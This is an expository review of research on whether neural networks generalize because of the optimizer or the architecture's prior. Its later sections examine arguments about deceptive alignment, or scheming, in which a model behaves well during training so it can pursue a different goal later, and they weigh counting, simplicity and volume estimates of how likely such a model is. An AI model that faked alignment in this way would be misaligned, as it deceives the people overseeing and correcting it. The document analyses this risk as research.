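| 128 | Standard | 2.20% |
| 512 | Standard | 2.67% |
| 512 | Four times higher | 2.14% |

The error more than doubled from the smallest batch size to the largest, although the posterior was the same throughout. Multiplying both the batch size and the learning rate by four, from the second row to the last, barely changed the error or the probabilities of the most common functions, as one would expect if noise were what mattered. With squared-error loss, though, larger batches generalized better, so the effect of noise depends on the loss.

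Part of the difference with cross-entropy may come from stopping runs at the end of the first epoch with no training errors. With 10,000 images, an epoch contains 313 updates at a batch size of 32 but only 20 at a batch size of 512, so a small-batch run could continue for hundreds of updates after it first fitted the data. Peleg and Hein found that all of SGD's improvement on guessed networks came after that point.

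Changing the optimizer had a similar effect on the function probabilities. Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. The distribution for Adam with a batch size of 32 closely resembled the one for RMSprop with a batch size of 128, so changing the batch size can have much the same effect as changing the optimizer.

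In 2022, Jonas Geiping and colleagues reported that gradient descent on the full training set can match SGD if it has explicit regularization, which suggests that good generalization does not require noise. But the regularization is part of the training procedure, so the result does not show that generalization is independent of the optimizer.

### Flatness

Keskar and colleagues thought that small batches work by leading the network to flat minima. A minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly when the parameters move away from it, and sharp if the loss rises quickly. Their measure takes the highest loss in a small box around the solution:

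sharpness = 100 × (highest loss in the box − loss at the solution) / (1 + loss at the solution)

With the larger of the two boxes, the large-batch solutions were between about 9 and 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones. The loss rose steeply in only around 5% of directions and was fairly flat in the rest.

Researchers commonly give two reasons to expect flat minima to generalize. The first is that small errors in the parameters do little harm at a flat minimum, so it takes fewer digits to specify and has a shorter description. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (Huang, Emam et al., 2019) gives the second, which is more geometric. A small change to the parameters moves the decision boundary slightly. If the boundary runs close to many training points, some of them end up on the wrong side and the loss rises sharply. A flat minimum therefore suggests that the boundary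 lies far from the training points.

The difficulty with sharpness is that it depends on the parameters as well as the function they compute. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and the loss is (ab − 1)². The settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function and have zero loss. But the curvature in the steepest direction is 2(a² + b²), which is 4 for the first setting and about 200 for the second. ReLU networks allow the same kind of rescaling, so their sharpness can be made arbitrarily high without changing their predictions.

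Experiments that vary sharpness directly also weaken the case that it explains generalization. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2023), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, measured sharpness as the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Higher learning rates lowered this curvature at every batch size, but with large batches the benefit for generalization sometimes vanished. Sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer designed to find flat regions, showed the same pattern. Changing the batch size and learning rate together could alter the curvature without affecting generalization. Batch normalization improved generalization without consistently lowering the curvature.

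Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with SGD, Adam and Muon, and used a measure of sharpness that allows for the rescaling of weights. Among runs of the same optimizer with a constant learning rate, sharper solutions had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.69. This relation did not hold across optimizers. Muon's solutions were less than half as sharp as SGD's or Adam's, but its gap was not correspondingly smaller.

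When the learning rate fell steadily during training, which is closer to normal practice, the correlation disappeared. Muon's solutions were the sharpest, at 0.71 against 0.56 for Adam and 0.32 for SGD, but Muon was also the most accurate, at 94% against 92% for the other two. The falling learning rate also raised SGD's accuracy from 80% to 92%. Most of that gain must have come from a better fit to the training data, because the gap between training and test accuracy stayed between 4 and 8 points in all the experiments.

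Flatness is therefore a poor way to compare optimizers, even if it is somewhat informative about different runs of the same one. It also describes only the region around one parameter setting, not the full volume of parameter space that produces the same function.

### Many optimizers, and the bad solutions they avoid

The strongest evidence against a large role for the choice of optimizer comes from experiments that compare many optimizers. Huang and colleagues trained a standard convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 13 methods, two of which do not follow the gradient. For comparison, they trained a linear model on pixel values and products of pairs of pixels. It had about 298,000 parameters and fitted the training set perfectly, but it scored only 49% on the test set. The neural network generalized far better than that with all 13 methods. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that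 the geometry of the loss function matters more than the optimizer.

The comparison shows that no particular optimizer is essential, but not that a method with no optimizer bias would do as well. The gradient methods in the test all improve a network step by step from a starting point, so they could share a bias that guess and check lacks. The linear model is also a weak baseline, and optimizers that all beat it can still differ by amounts that matter in practice.

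Huang and colleagues found solutions close to the path SGD takes that fit the training data but generalize poorly. They poisoned the loss by rewarding mistakes, as Scherlis and Belrose did. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network reached 97.1% test accuracy and a poisoned one 28.2%, though both had the same architecture and starting weights and classified every training image correctly. On a simpler task with two spirals of points, they started poisoned training from the network's state after every tenth epoch of an ordinary run. Each time, it found a nearby solution that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new points, while the ordinary run ended at 98.5%.

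Huang and colleagues attribute SGD's success to good basins having much more volume than bad ones, much as Mingard and colleagues do. Their poisoning experiment, like the other one, is consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it, because poisoning changes the loss.

Starting SGD from deliberately bad weights is a better test, because it changes only the starting point and leaves the loss the same. Shengchao Liu and colleagues reported in 2019 that SGD can then reach networks that fit the training data but generalize badly. Das and colleagues found that, at low learning rates, a badly chosen scale for the starting weights can also harm generalization considerably. So although good solutions occupy a large volume, SGD does not reach them from every starting point. Guess and check has no starting point, so it cannot fail in this way.

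## Whether optimizer effects are only second-order

In one of the digit experiments by Mingard and colleagues, changing the batch size more than doubled the test error while the Bayesian posterior stayed the same. They still call such effects second-order, though they consider them important in practice. They argue that researchers mix up two questions about generalization: why a network with far more parameters than training examples generalizes at all, and how to improve a network that already generalizes reasonably well. They hold that the posterior explains the first, and that batch size, learning rate and choice of optimizer matter mainly for the second.

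Mingard and colleagues count both optimizer choice and architectural refinements, such as adding max-pooling to a convolutional network, as tuning. So the distinction between tuning and the basic question of why networks generalize doesn't separate architecture from the optimizer. If small differences between optimizers showed that the optimizer has little to do with the basic question, small differences between good architectures would show the same about architecture.

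### Testing the premises

The argument starts from the fact that, among functions that fit the training data, those that generalize badly vastly outnumber those that generalize well. Something must therefore strongly favour the ones that generalize well, and nobody in this dispute rejects that.

The next premise is that the differences between optimizers are small compared with their shared lead over chance. The evidence for this is good on ordinary image tasks. Keskar and colleagues found gaps of at most about five percentage points between batch sizes. Jonas Geiping and colleagues removed SGD's noise by training an 18-layer residual network on full batches, with explicit regularization. According to *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the network reached 95.67% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, which is comparable to a tuned SGD baseline. The premise fails on some other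 tasks, such as the one where a network trained with simplified Muon fitted its data perfectly but could not handle new pairings of inputs and outputs.

Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimizers could still share a bias. They write that if an optimizer supplies the bias needed to explain why networks generalize at all, plain gradient descent must already have most of it. Plain gradient descent could therefore still be the source, and ruling that out requires a comparison without an optimizer.

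Tom Goldstein and co-authors have made the best case of this kind, by removing one supposed ingredient of SGD after another. Geiping and colleagues removed the noise, Pattern Search removed the gradients, and guess and check removed step-by-step improvement. The networks generalized every time, and Chiang and colleagues concluded that the effect is "generic". But networks that still generalize without an ingredient may generalize much less well. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3% on the task where guess and check reached 82.8%.

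The remaining premise is that the posterior already contains most of the bias. Mingard and colleagues wrote that SGD would be an important source of inductive bias if the probability that it finds a function, P_SGD(f|S), differed significantly from the function's Bayesian posterior probability, P_B(f|S). By this test, whether SGD is an important source of bias depends on the data. The two probabilities are similar for 10,000 clean digits but differ significantly when some of the labels are random. Guessing and SGD also differ significantly with 16 digits.

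Whether the optimizer's effect is only second-order also depends on the shape of the network. Alexander and colleagues proved that in very wide matrix factorizations, choosing weights at random until they fit the training data generalizes no better than chance, while gradient descent from small weights can succeed. The optimizer therefore explains generalization in that case. But they also proved that depth can make gradient descent unnecessary, and they conclude that even in simple settings "there may not be a simple answer". Because these proofs concern a simplified model, they avoid the confounding factors that troubled the guessing experiments. The proofs refute any claim that architecture always explains generalization, but they don't show which explanation is right for image classifiers.

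Even if a posterior generalizes well, we still need to explain why. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) observes that any predictor favours simplicity under some measure of description length. Saying that the prior favours simplicity therefore explains little until someone specifies the measure and shows that real data are also simple by that measure.

### What counts as small

With 100 test images, the average labelling has a posterior probability of about 10^(−30). The few tens of labellings that dominate Mingard and colleagues' main experiment are roughly 28 orders of magnitude more probable. The probabilities of these labellings under SGD and under the posterior usually differ by less than one order of magnitude, so on the logarithmic scale that the paper uses, the architecture accounts for nearly all of SGD's preference for them.

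The same scale makes a large change in accuracy look tiny. The smallest batch size in their experiment gave an average of 1.13 errors per 100 images, and the largest gave 2.67. If errors on different images were independent and each was unlikely, the chance of a perfect score would be about 32% in the first case and 7% in the second. The error rate has grown by a factor of 2.4, but the probability of the perfect labelling has moved by less than one order of magnitude out of thirty. (The thirty is itself a product of the test set. Every extra image halves the average probability, so 1,000 images would give about 300 orders of magnitude, and the disagreement between SGD and the posterior would grow as well.)

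Accuracy allows two other comparisons between random fitting and gradient training. The first is the share of gradient training's gain over chance that random fitting recovers. In the guessing experiment, chance is 50%, so guessing recovers 32.8 of SGD's 46.3 points, or 71%. The second is the ratio of their error rates. Guessing's error rate is 17.2%, which is 4.6 times SGD's 3.7%. The table also includes the base model from the volume estimates by Pakman and colleagues, compared with full-batch gradient descent.

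| Task | Training images | Share of the gain recovered | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 7, guessing against SGD | 16 | 71% | 4.6 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 30 | 38% | 1.7 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 600 | 83% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 30 | 44% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten classes | 600 | 86% | 1.4 |

On MNIST, more data makes the optimizer less important by one measure and more important by the other. On Fashion-MNIST, it makes the optimizer less important by both measures. The choice of gradient method also matters. When the comparison is with mini-batch SGD, the MNIST ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.4 instead of rising.

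Pakman and colleagues argue that the two biases are complementary and that the amount of data sets their relative importance. With few images, the networks that fit the data vary widely in accuracy, and gradient training finds unusually good ones. As the data grow, the volume of fitting networks concentrates in a narrower range of accuracies, which happened for every model and both datasets. They say that the typical fitting network then approaches the accuracy that gradient training achieves. The shares in the table support this, but the MNIST error ratios do not. The narrowing doesn't settle it either, because it makes the accuracy of a randomly chosen fitting network more predictable without necessarily bringing it closer to that of gradient descent.

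Pakman and colleagues also regard the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias, so they don't treat the volume hypothesis as a separate explanation of generalization.

The basic question is about beating chance, so the share of the gain is the natural measure for it, but that measure becomes nearly useless at high accuracy. If random fitting reached 98% on a two-class task and SGD reached 99.5%, random fitting would recover 97% of the gain while making four times as many errors, which would matter to anyone choosing a training method.

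Both measures also depend on the test data. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *The Rich and the Simple* that gradient descent learned a straight boundary between two classes, while Adam learned a curved one that was closer to the best possible. Two such boundaries can agree on most test points but disagree where data are sparse. Adam did better on datasets with misleading correlations, where the simplest rule is wrong.

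### Whether the two contributions can be separated

Peleg and Hein separated the architecture's contribution from the optimizer's by checking whether a change to the network, such as extra width or depth, affected random guessing of weights as well as SGD. Their best argument that the optimizer matters is that SGD found functions that generalized better than those found by guessing, whether it started from ordinary random weights or from guessed networks that already fitted the training data. The volume of weight space that each function occupies among fitting networks cannot explain this difference.

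This way of dividing the credit works less well when two causes interact. Suppose guessing scores 80% with either a narrow or a wide network, while SGD scores 90% with the narrow one and 96% with the wide one. If we start with guessing and a narrow network, widening the network first gains nothing, and switching to SGD then gains 16 points. If we switch to SGD first, we gain 10 points, and widening the network then gains another 6. The credit assigned to width is therefore either 0 or 6 points, depending on the order, because those 6 points require both a wide network and SGD.

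An architecture and a weight distribution make some functions far more probable than others before any optimizer selects among them. The dispute is about this effect, but it is missing from a common division of roles in which the architecture determines which functions are possible and the optimizer selects one of them. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) divides the roles this way, and holds the architecture fixed because controlled comparisons between architectures are "delicate".

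Feature learning is also hard to attribute to either the architecture or the optimizer. Mingard, Louis and colleagues expect it to be one of SGD's main contributions, and infinitely wide networks lack it. But *A simple mean field model of feature learning* finds it in the posterior of a two-layer network, where it appears abruptly, as a phase transition. That posterior doesn't depend on the training path, so some of the advantage of trained networks over the infinite-width posterior may come from their finite width rather than from SGD.

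Wilson avoids the problem of dividing credit. On this view, a learner needs a flexible class of functions and a soft preference for simple ones, meaning a preference that rules nothing out. The preference can come from the architecture, a penalty on the weights, or simply a larger number of parameters. The supporting theorem is indifferent to the source:

test error ≤ training error + √([ln(1/Q(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n)

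Here n is the number of training examples, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Q(f) can be any probability distribution over functions chosen before seeing the data, so it need not be the network's own prior, P(f). A convenient choice gives higher probability to functions that compress to smaller files. If a network trained on 50,000 examples compresses to 1,000 bits, its test error is at most about 8 percentage points above its training error, with 95% confidence. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of parameters.

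This recipe is appealing because it works after training with any optimizer, but for the same reason it can't distinguish between the two explanations. A network may compress well because most networks that fit the data do, or because SGD made it compressible. Wilson goes further and argues that the biases of stochastic training are not necessary for generalization, because good fits occupy far more volume than bad ones. This claim rests partly on Chiang and colleagues' guessing result, which looks much weaker after Peleg and Hein's experiments. Wilson also suggests that adding parameters increases the relative volume of simple solutions, but Peleg and Hein found that extra width hardly helped guessing.

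Madhow and Wang, who take the architectural side in the most recent of these papers, ask whether optimizers need to be "secret geniuses". They prove that optimizers don't, provided a small network explains the data and there are enough examples. Under their theorem, the optimizer could still have a large effect when examples are scarce.

### Language models

Almost all this evidence concerns networks that fit their training data perfectly. A large language model sees most of its training text only once and never reaches zero training error, partly because the next word is often uncertain. P_B(f|S) includes only functions with zero training error, so it cannot describe such a model.

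The basic question also changes for language models, which Wilson notes often don't have more parameters than training data. When each batch of text is new, the loss on it before the update already measures performance on unseen text. So for text like the training text, there is no puzzle about why a model that could have memorized its training data generalizes instead.

The natural fix is to replace P_B(f|S) with a Boltzmann posterior, which favours low loss without requiring a perfect fit. Dziugaite and Roy's theorem on small teachers covers a similar distribution, but Madhow and Wang's version for cross-entropy loss does not apply to the Boltzmann posterior because it still considers only networks that fit the training data.

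Under this posterior, the balance between prior and data depends on the amount of text. Suppose two models' losses differ by 0.01 per token over a trillion tokens. At a temperature of 1, the posterior favours the better model by a factor of e^(10,000,000,000), or about 4.3 billion orders of magnitude, if the prior favours neither. In the comparison of six optimizers, Muon's loss was about 0.07 below Adam's. Optimizer effects could therefore look enormous here on the same logarithmic scale that made them look negligible on digits. But much of such a difference reflects how far each optimizer lowered the loss in the training it had, rather than which of several equally good fits it preferred.

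Preferences among functions matter again on inputs unlike the training text, because many functions that predict the training text equally well can differ there. Evidence about where those preferences come from is limited. Wilson reports that larger language models generate more compressible sequences and treats this as a stronger simplicity bias, but either the architecture or the training could have produced it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes another 2026 study, which found transformers so strongly biased towards simplicity that they fail to learn from some specially constructed noisy datasets. Because that study also used trained networks, it shows that a strong preference for simplicity can survive training or arise from it, and that the preference can do harm.

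Fine-tuning is closer to the setting of the original dispute, because a developer may pass over a small dataset several times until the model fits it. But fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so the relevant prior is a distribution over networks near that model rather than over random weights. Models pretrained with AdamW and Muon have different weights and internal signals, which affect what they later learn and forget. The pretraining optimizer's bias therefore becomes part of the prior for fine-tuning.

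## Use of the claim in arguments about deceptive AI

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI ask which of many equally good fits training selects because they worry about deceptive alignment, also called scheming, in which a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue a different goal later. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, points out that such a model behaves exactly as a trustworthy one would throughout training. Behaviour during training therefore cannot distinguish the two, and which one training produces depends on its bias among equally good fits.

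The talk gives a harmless example in which a network learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another, and is then tested on the same shapes with their colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by form fit the training data equally well, but networks consistently sort by colour.

### What alignment researchers take from the sampling experiments

Hubinger distinguishes training with high path dependence, where the result depends on what the network happens to learn early on, from training with low path dependence, where similar runs all end at essentially the same simple solution. Hubinger thinks low path dependence is slightly more likely, partly because of work by Mingard and colleagues.

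According to the talk, the experiment compared how often gradient descent and random sampling produce "a particular final set of weights", and the similar results suggest that deep learning's biases are "mostly explained by just a Gaussian prior" on the weights. It actually compared functions, not weights, and counted two functions as the same if they gave the same labels on a small test set. If a deceptive model and a trustworthy one agreed on every test input, the experiment would add their probabilities together and would not show how often each occurs.

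Sampling from the posterior is also different from low path dependence. In the main experiment, SGD runs ended at hundreds of different functions. Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence includes a study in which copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes generalized very differently. A Bayesian sampler could also produce that result if the posterior were spread over functions that agree on the training task and differ elsewhere. If deceptive functions made up 10% of the posterior probability, about one run in ten would produce a deceptive model.

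Joar Skalse, a co-author of the perceptron proofs, makes a more modest argument that doesn't require SGD to sample functions by volume. Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that only a bias towards low-complexity functions can explain why networks generalize. Skalse expects that finding out where this bias comes from would help with alignment by making networks easier to predict.

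### Counting functions or weighing volumes

Hubinger first estimates the chance of deception by counting the different models that would behave as intended. In his analogy, God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he shares God's values, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he is afraid of hell. Only one set of values produces a Jesus, and a limited number of ways of identifying the Bible produce a Luther, but a Pascal can care about anything. Pascal represents the deceptive model, which can have almost any long-term goal.

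Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* makes a similar argument that, other things equal, we should expect a schemer, because a schemer can earn high reward with a wide range of goals, while a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific one. Carlsmith finds a looser version more convincing, in which a model seems to have many ways to become a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless something about training prevents it. Neither version relies on parameter volumes.

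Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer both versions with a parody. Trained networks do generalize, but the same kind of counting would lead us to expect overfitting, because a network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new inputs. Their example is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and about 10^430,100,828 ways to answer them all. Almost none of the functions that fit the 992 training problems get even half of the others right.

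They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The rule gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with an old puzzle about the chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The puzzle has no answer until we specify how to draw the chord. The chance is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint.

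For neural networks, the parameter distribution specifies how to draw a function. If SGD samples from the Bayesian posterior, the odds of a deceptive model are

P_B(deceptive | S) / P_B(aligned | S) = (N_d / N_a) × (V_d / V_a)

N_d and N_a are the numbers of deceptive and aligned functions that fit the training data, and V_d and V_a are their average volumes. Counting functions gives only N_d/N_a. In the digit experiment, labellings with few errors were vastly outnumbered, but the posterior still favoured them because their average volume was so much larger.

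In reply to the essay, Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake but said the argument had always been about ways of implementing them. If some data points lie on a line, only one line fits them, but so do countless other functions. However, countless programs compute that line, because one can add any amount of irrelevant code to the shortest one. Counting programs therefore predicts generalization. The parody does not refute this reasoning, which Buzaglo and colleagues turned into a theorem about spare parameters.

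However, the reply leaves V_d / V_a unknown. Hubinger acknowledged that we do not understand the parameter space of real networks well enough to do the count for them. Belrose, who later estimated volumes with Scherlis, suggested using the Gaussian process that describes very wide networks. Hubinger liked the idea but thought it would be hard to connect such low-level quantities to deception, and neither produced a calculation.

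Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument cannot justify a probability that low, because it doesn't show that deceptive functions have small volumes. They also offer some evidence about networks' biases, but none of it measures those volumes.

People still use the counting argument. A commenter on their essay cites the online resources for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which explain that an AI may not pursue its intended goal "because there are many ways to perform well in training".

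In the discussion of the 2026 post, another commenter applied the argument directly to weights, claiming that some weight settings of an enormous transformer would give a superintelligent system, but only a tiny fraction of those systems would be friendly. The post's author replied that most DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would probably give an animal without legs, yet evolution often produces legs. The same objection applies when comparing volumes of weight space, because the commenter considered all intelligent networks, while the posterior covers networks that fit a particular training set. Fitting that set might rule out nearly all the unfriendly networks or hardly any.

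### From simple functions to simple goals

Hubinger also argues from simplicity rather than counting. He treats a model as a combination of knowledge of the world, a procedure for planning, and a goal. He assumes that every capable model needs much the same knowledge and planning, so models differ in complexity mainly because of their goals. An aligned model must contain either the developers' whole goal or a reliable way of identifying it. A deceptive model needs only some long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, because it can use its knowledge of the world to work out what training rewards.

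Suppose the developers' goal takes 1,000 bits to describe and the gold-coin goal takes 50. If each extra bit halves the probability, the deceptive model is 2^950, or about 10^286, times as likely. The advantage grows as the developers' goal becomes more complicated. But Hubinger notes that a bias towards fast computation would count against a deceptive model, because it has to do extra reasoning before each action.

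The experiments on random networks don't justify halving the probability of a goal for each bit in its description, because a short description doesn't guarantee a large volume in parameter space. *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, which introduced many alignment researchers to this work, gives as an example of a simple function one that reports whether an image has an even number of black pixels. Random networks almost never compute this function, known as parity. A goal that can be described in a few words could likewise be hard for a network to represent.

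The experiments also measured the complexity of outputs, and none looked for goals inside a network. Belrose and Pope doubt that a network will have a separate component for its goal. Keeping planning general enough to serve any goal is inefficient, because the network must store information that its actual task never needs. In their view, "goal" is a label people use to summarize behaviour, so it makes no sense to assign probabilities to goals first and derive the behaviour from them.

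Another argument against scheming is that networks are biased towards functions whose output changes little when the input changes, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that its deception could succeed. This bias fits what De Palma and colleagues proved about random networks. But any capable language model changes its answer when someone adds the word "not" to a question, so training can produce such sensitivity when the data require it. The bias would make scheming less likely only if good performance in training did not already require the same sensitivity.

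Hubinger simplifies further by comparing only the simplest model of each kind, on the grounds that it accounts for most of the probability. Whether it does depends on how steeply probability falls as complexity increases. In the tanh networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, the simplest functions did not account for most of the probability with either small or large random weights.

In one experiment, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. A commenter on the essay notes that placing the coin at random in just a couple of percent of the training levels fixed the problem, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those levels. Another commenter replies that this agent could not plan a deception. If a model can, almost any goal is compatible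 with good behaviour in training, so more varied training levels would not narrow down its goal in the same way.

### From digit classifiers to large models

*Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks* warns that the sampling results may not hold for larger networks and harder problems. Training methods are a bigger obstacle to applying the results than size is. In 2022, Hubinger guessed that pretraining alone would not make language models deceptive, because predicting text is such a simple objective. The worry was greater for later stages, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for responses that people prefer. A prior over random weights does not describe that stage or other fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the training data also depend on what the model does, so there is no fixed training set S on which to condition the prior. Hubinger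 cites reinforcement learning as an area where identical setups can give very different results.

### The objection from singular learning theory

An argument about volumes also requires a way to measure them, and researchers often use the flatness of the loss around a trained network as a guide, assuming that good solutions lie in broad basins. Hoogland (2023), in *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, objects that generalization is "not just a question of broad basins". The objection comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed.

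Because many parameter settings compute the same function, the lowest points of the loss usually form valley floors instead of isolated points. The floors can cross or come to a point, and such places are called singularities. A network with two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1, shows why they matter:

| Loss | Where the loss is zero | Area with loss below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | A single point | 0.000003 |
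| a² | A line | 0.004 |
| a²b² | Two crossing lines | 0.032 |

Two separate lines would have an area of about 0.008. The crossing lines have four times that area because the valleys widen toward the crossing. Measuring the curvature at one point on a line would not detect this widening, and at the crossing the curvature is zero in every direction, so it gives no finite estimate of the area.

The theory summarizes this geometry in a number λ, the learning coefficient. As the threshold ε on the loss gets smaller, the volume below it shrinks roughly like ε^λ. In the table, λ is 1 for the single point and 1/2 for the other two. For a Bayesian learner with n training examples, the probability of a region of parameter space is roughly e^(−F), where

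F = nL + λ ln n

and L is the lowest average loss in the region. Suppose one solution has a λ of 10 and another has a λ of 50 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. The posterior favours the first solution up to about 43,000 examples and the second one after that.

If a deceptive solution and an aligned one had the same loss, the odds would shift toward the one with the lower λ as the data grew. With a difference of 10 in λ, ten times as much data would shift the odds by a factor of 10^10. Directions in which the parameters can move without affecting the loss lower λ. A deceptive model could have more of these directions if its goal could vary without changing its behavior in training, but any extra machinery it needed for deception would raise λ. No one in this debate has measured which effect is larger.

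The objection applies to estimates based on curvature at a single point. It does not apply to volume as Mingard and colleagues define it, because they count every parameter setting that computes a function, including those near singularities. Hoogland expects low curvature to remain a useful, if imperfect, sign that a particular network will generalize. In the discussion of *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, a defender of the theory calls the broad-basin intuition largely correct but in need of heavy caveats.

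*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) presents the theory as a basis for interpreting and aligning models, and compares it to the science that made steam engines safer. But the formula for F describes a Bayesian posterior, so it applies to trained networks only if SGD is somehow linked to Bayesian inference. In the earlier essay, Hoogland was not convinced that networks perform Bayesian inference and called this the biggest source of doubt about the theory.
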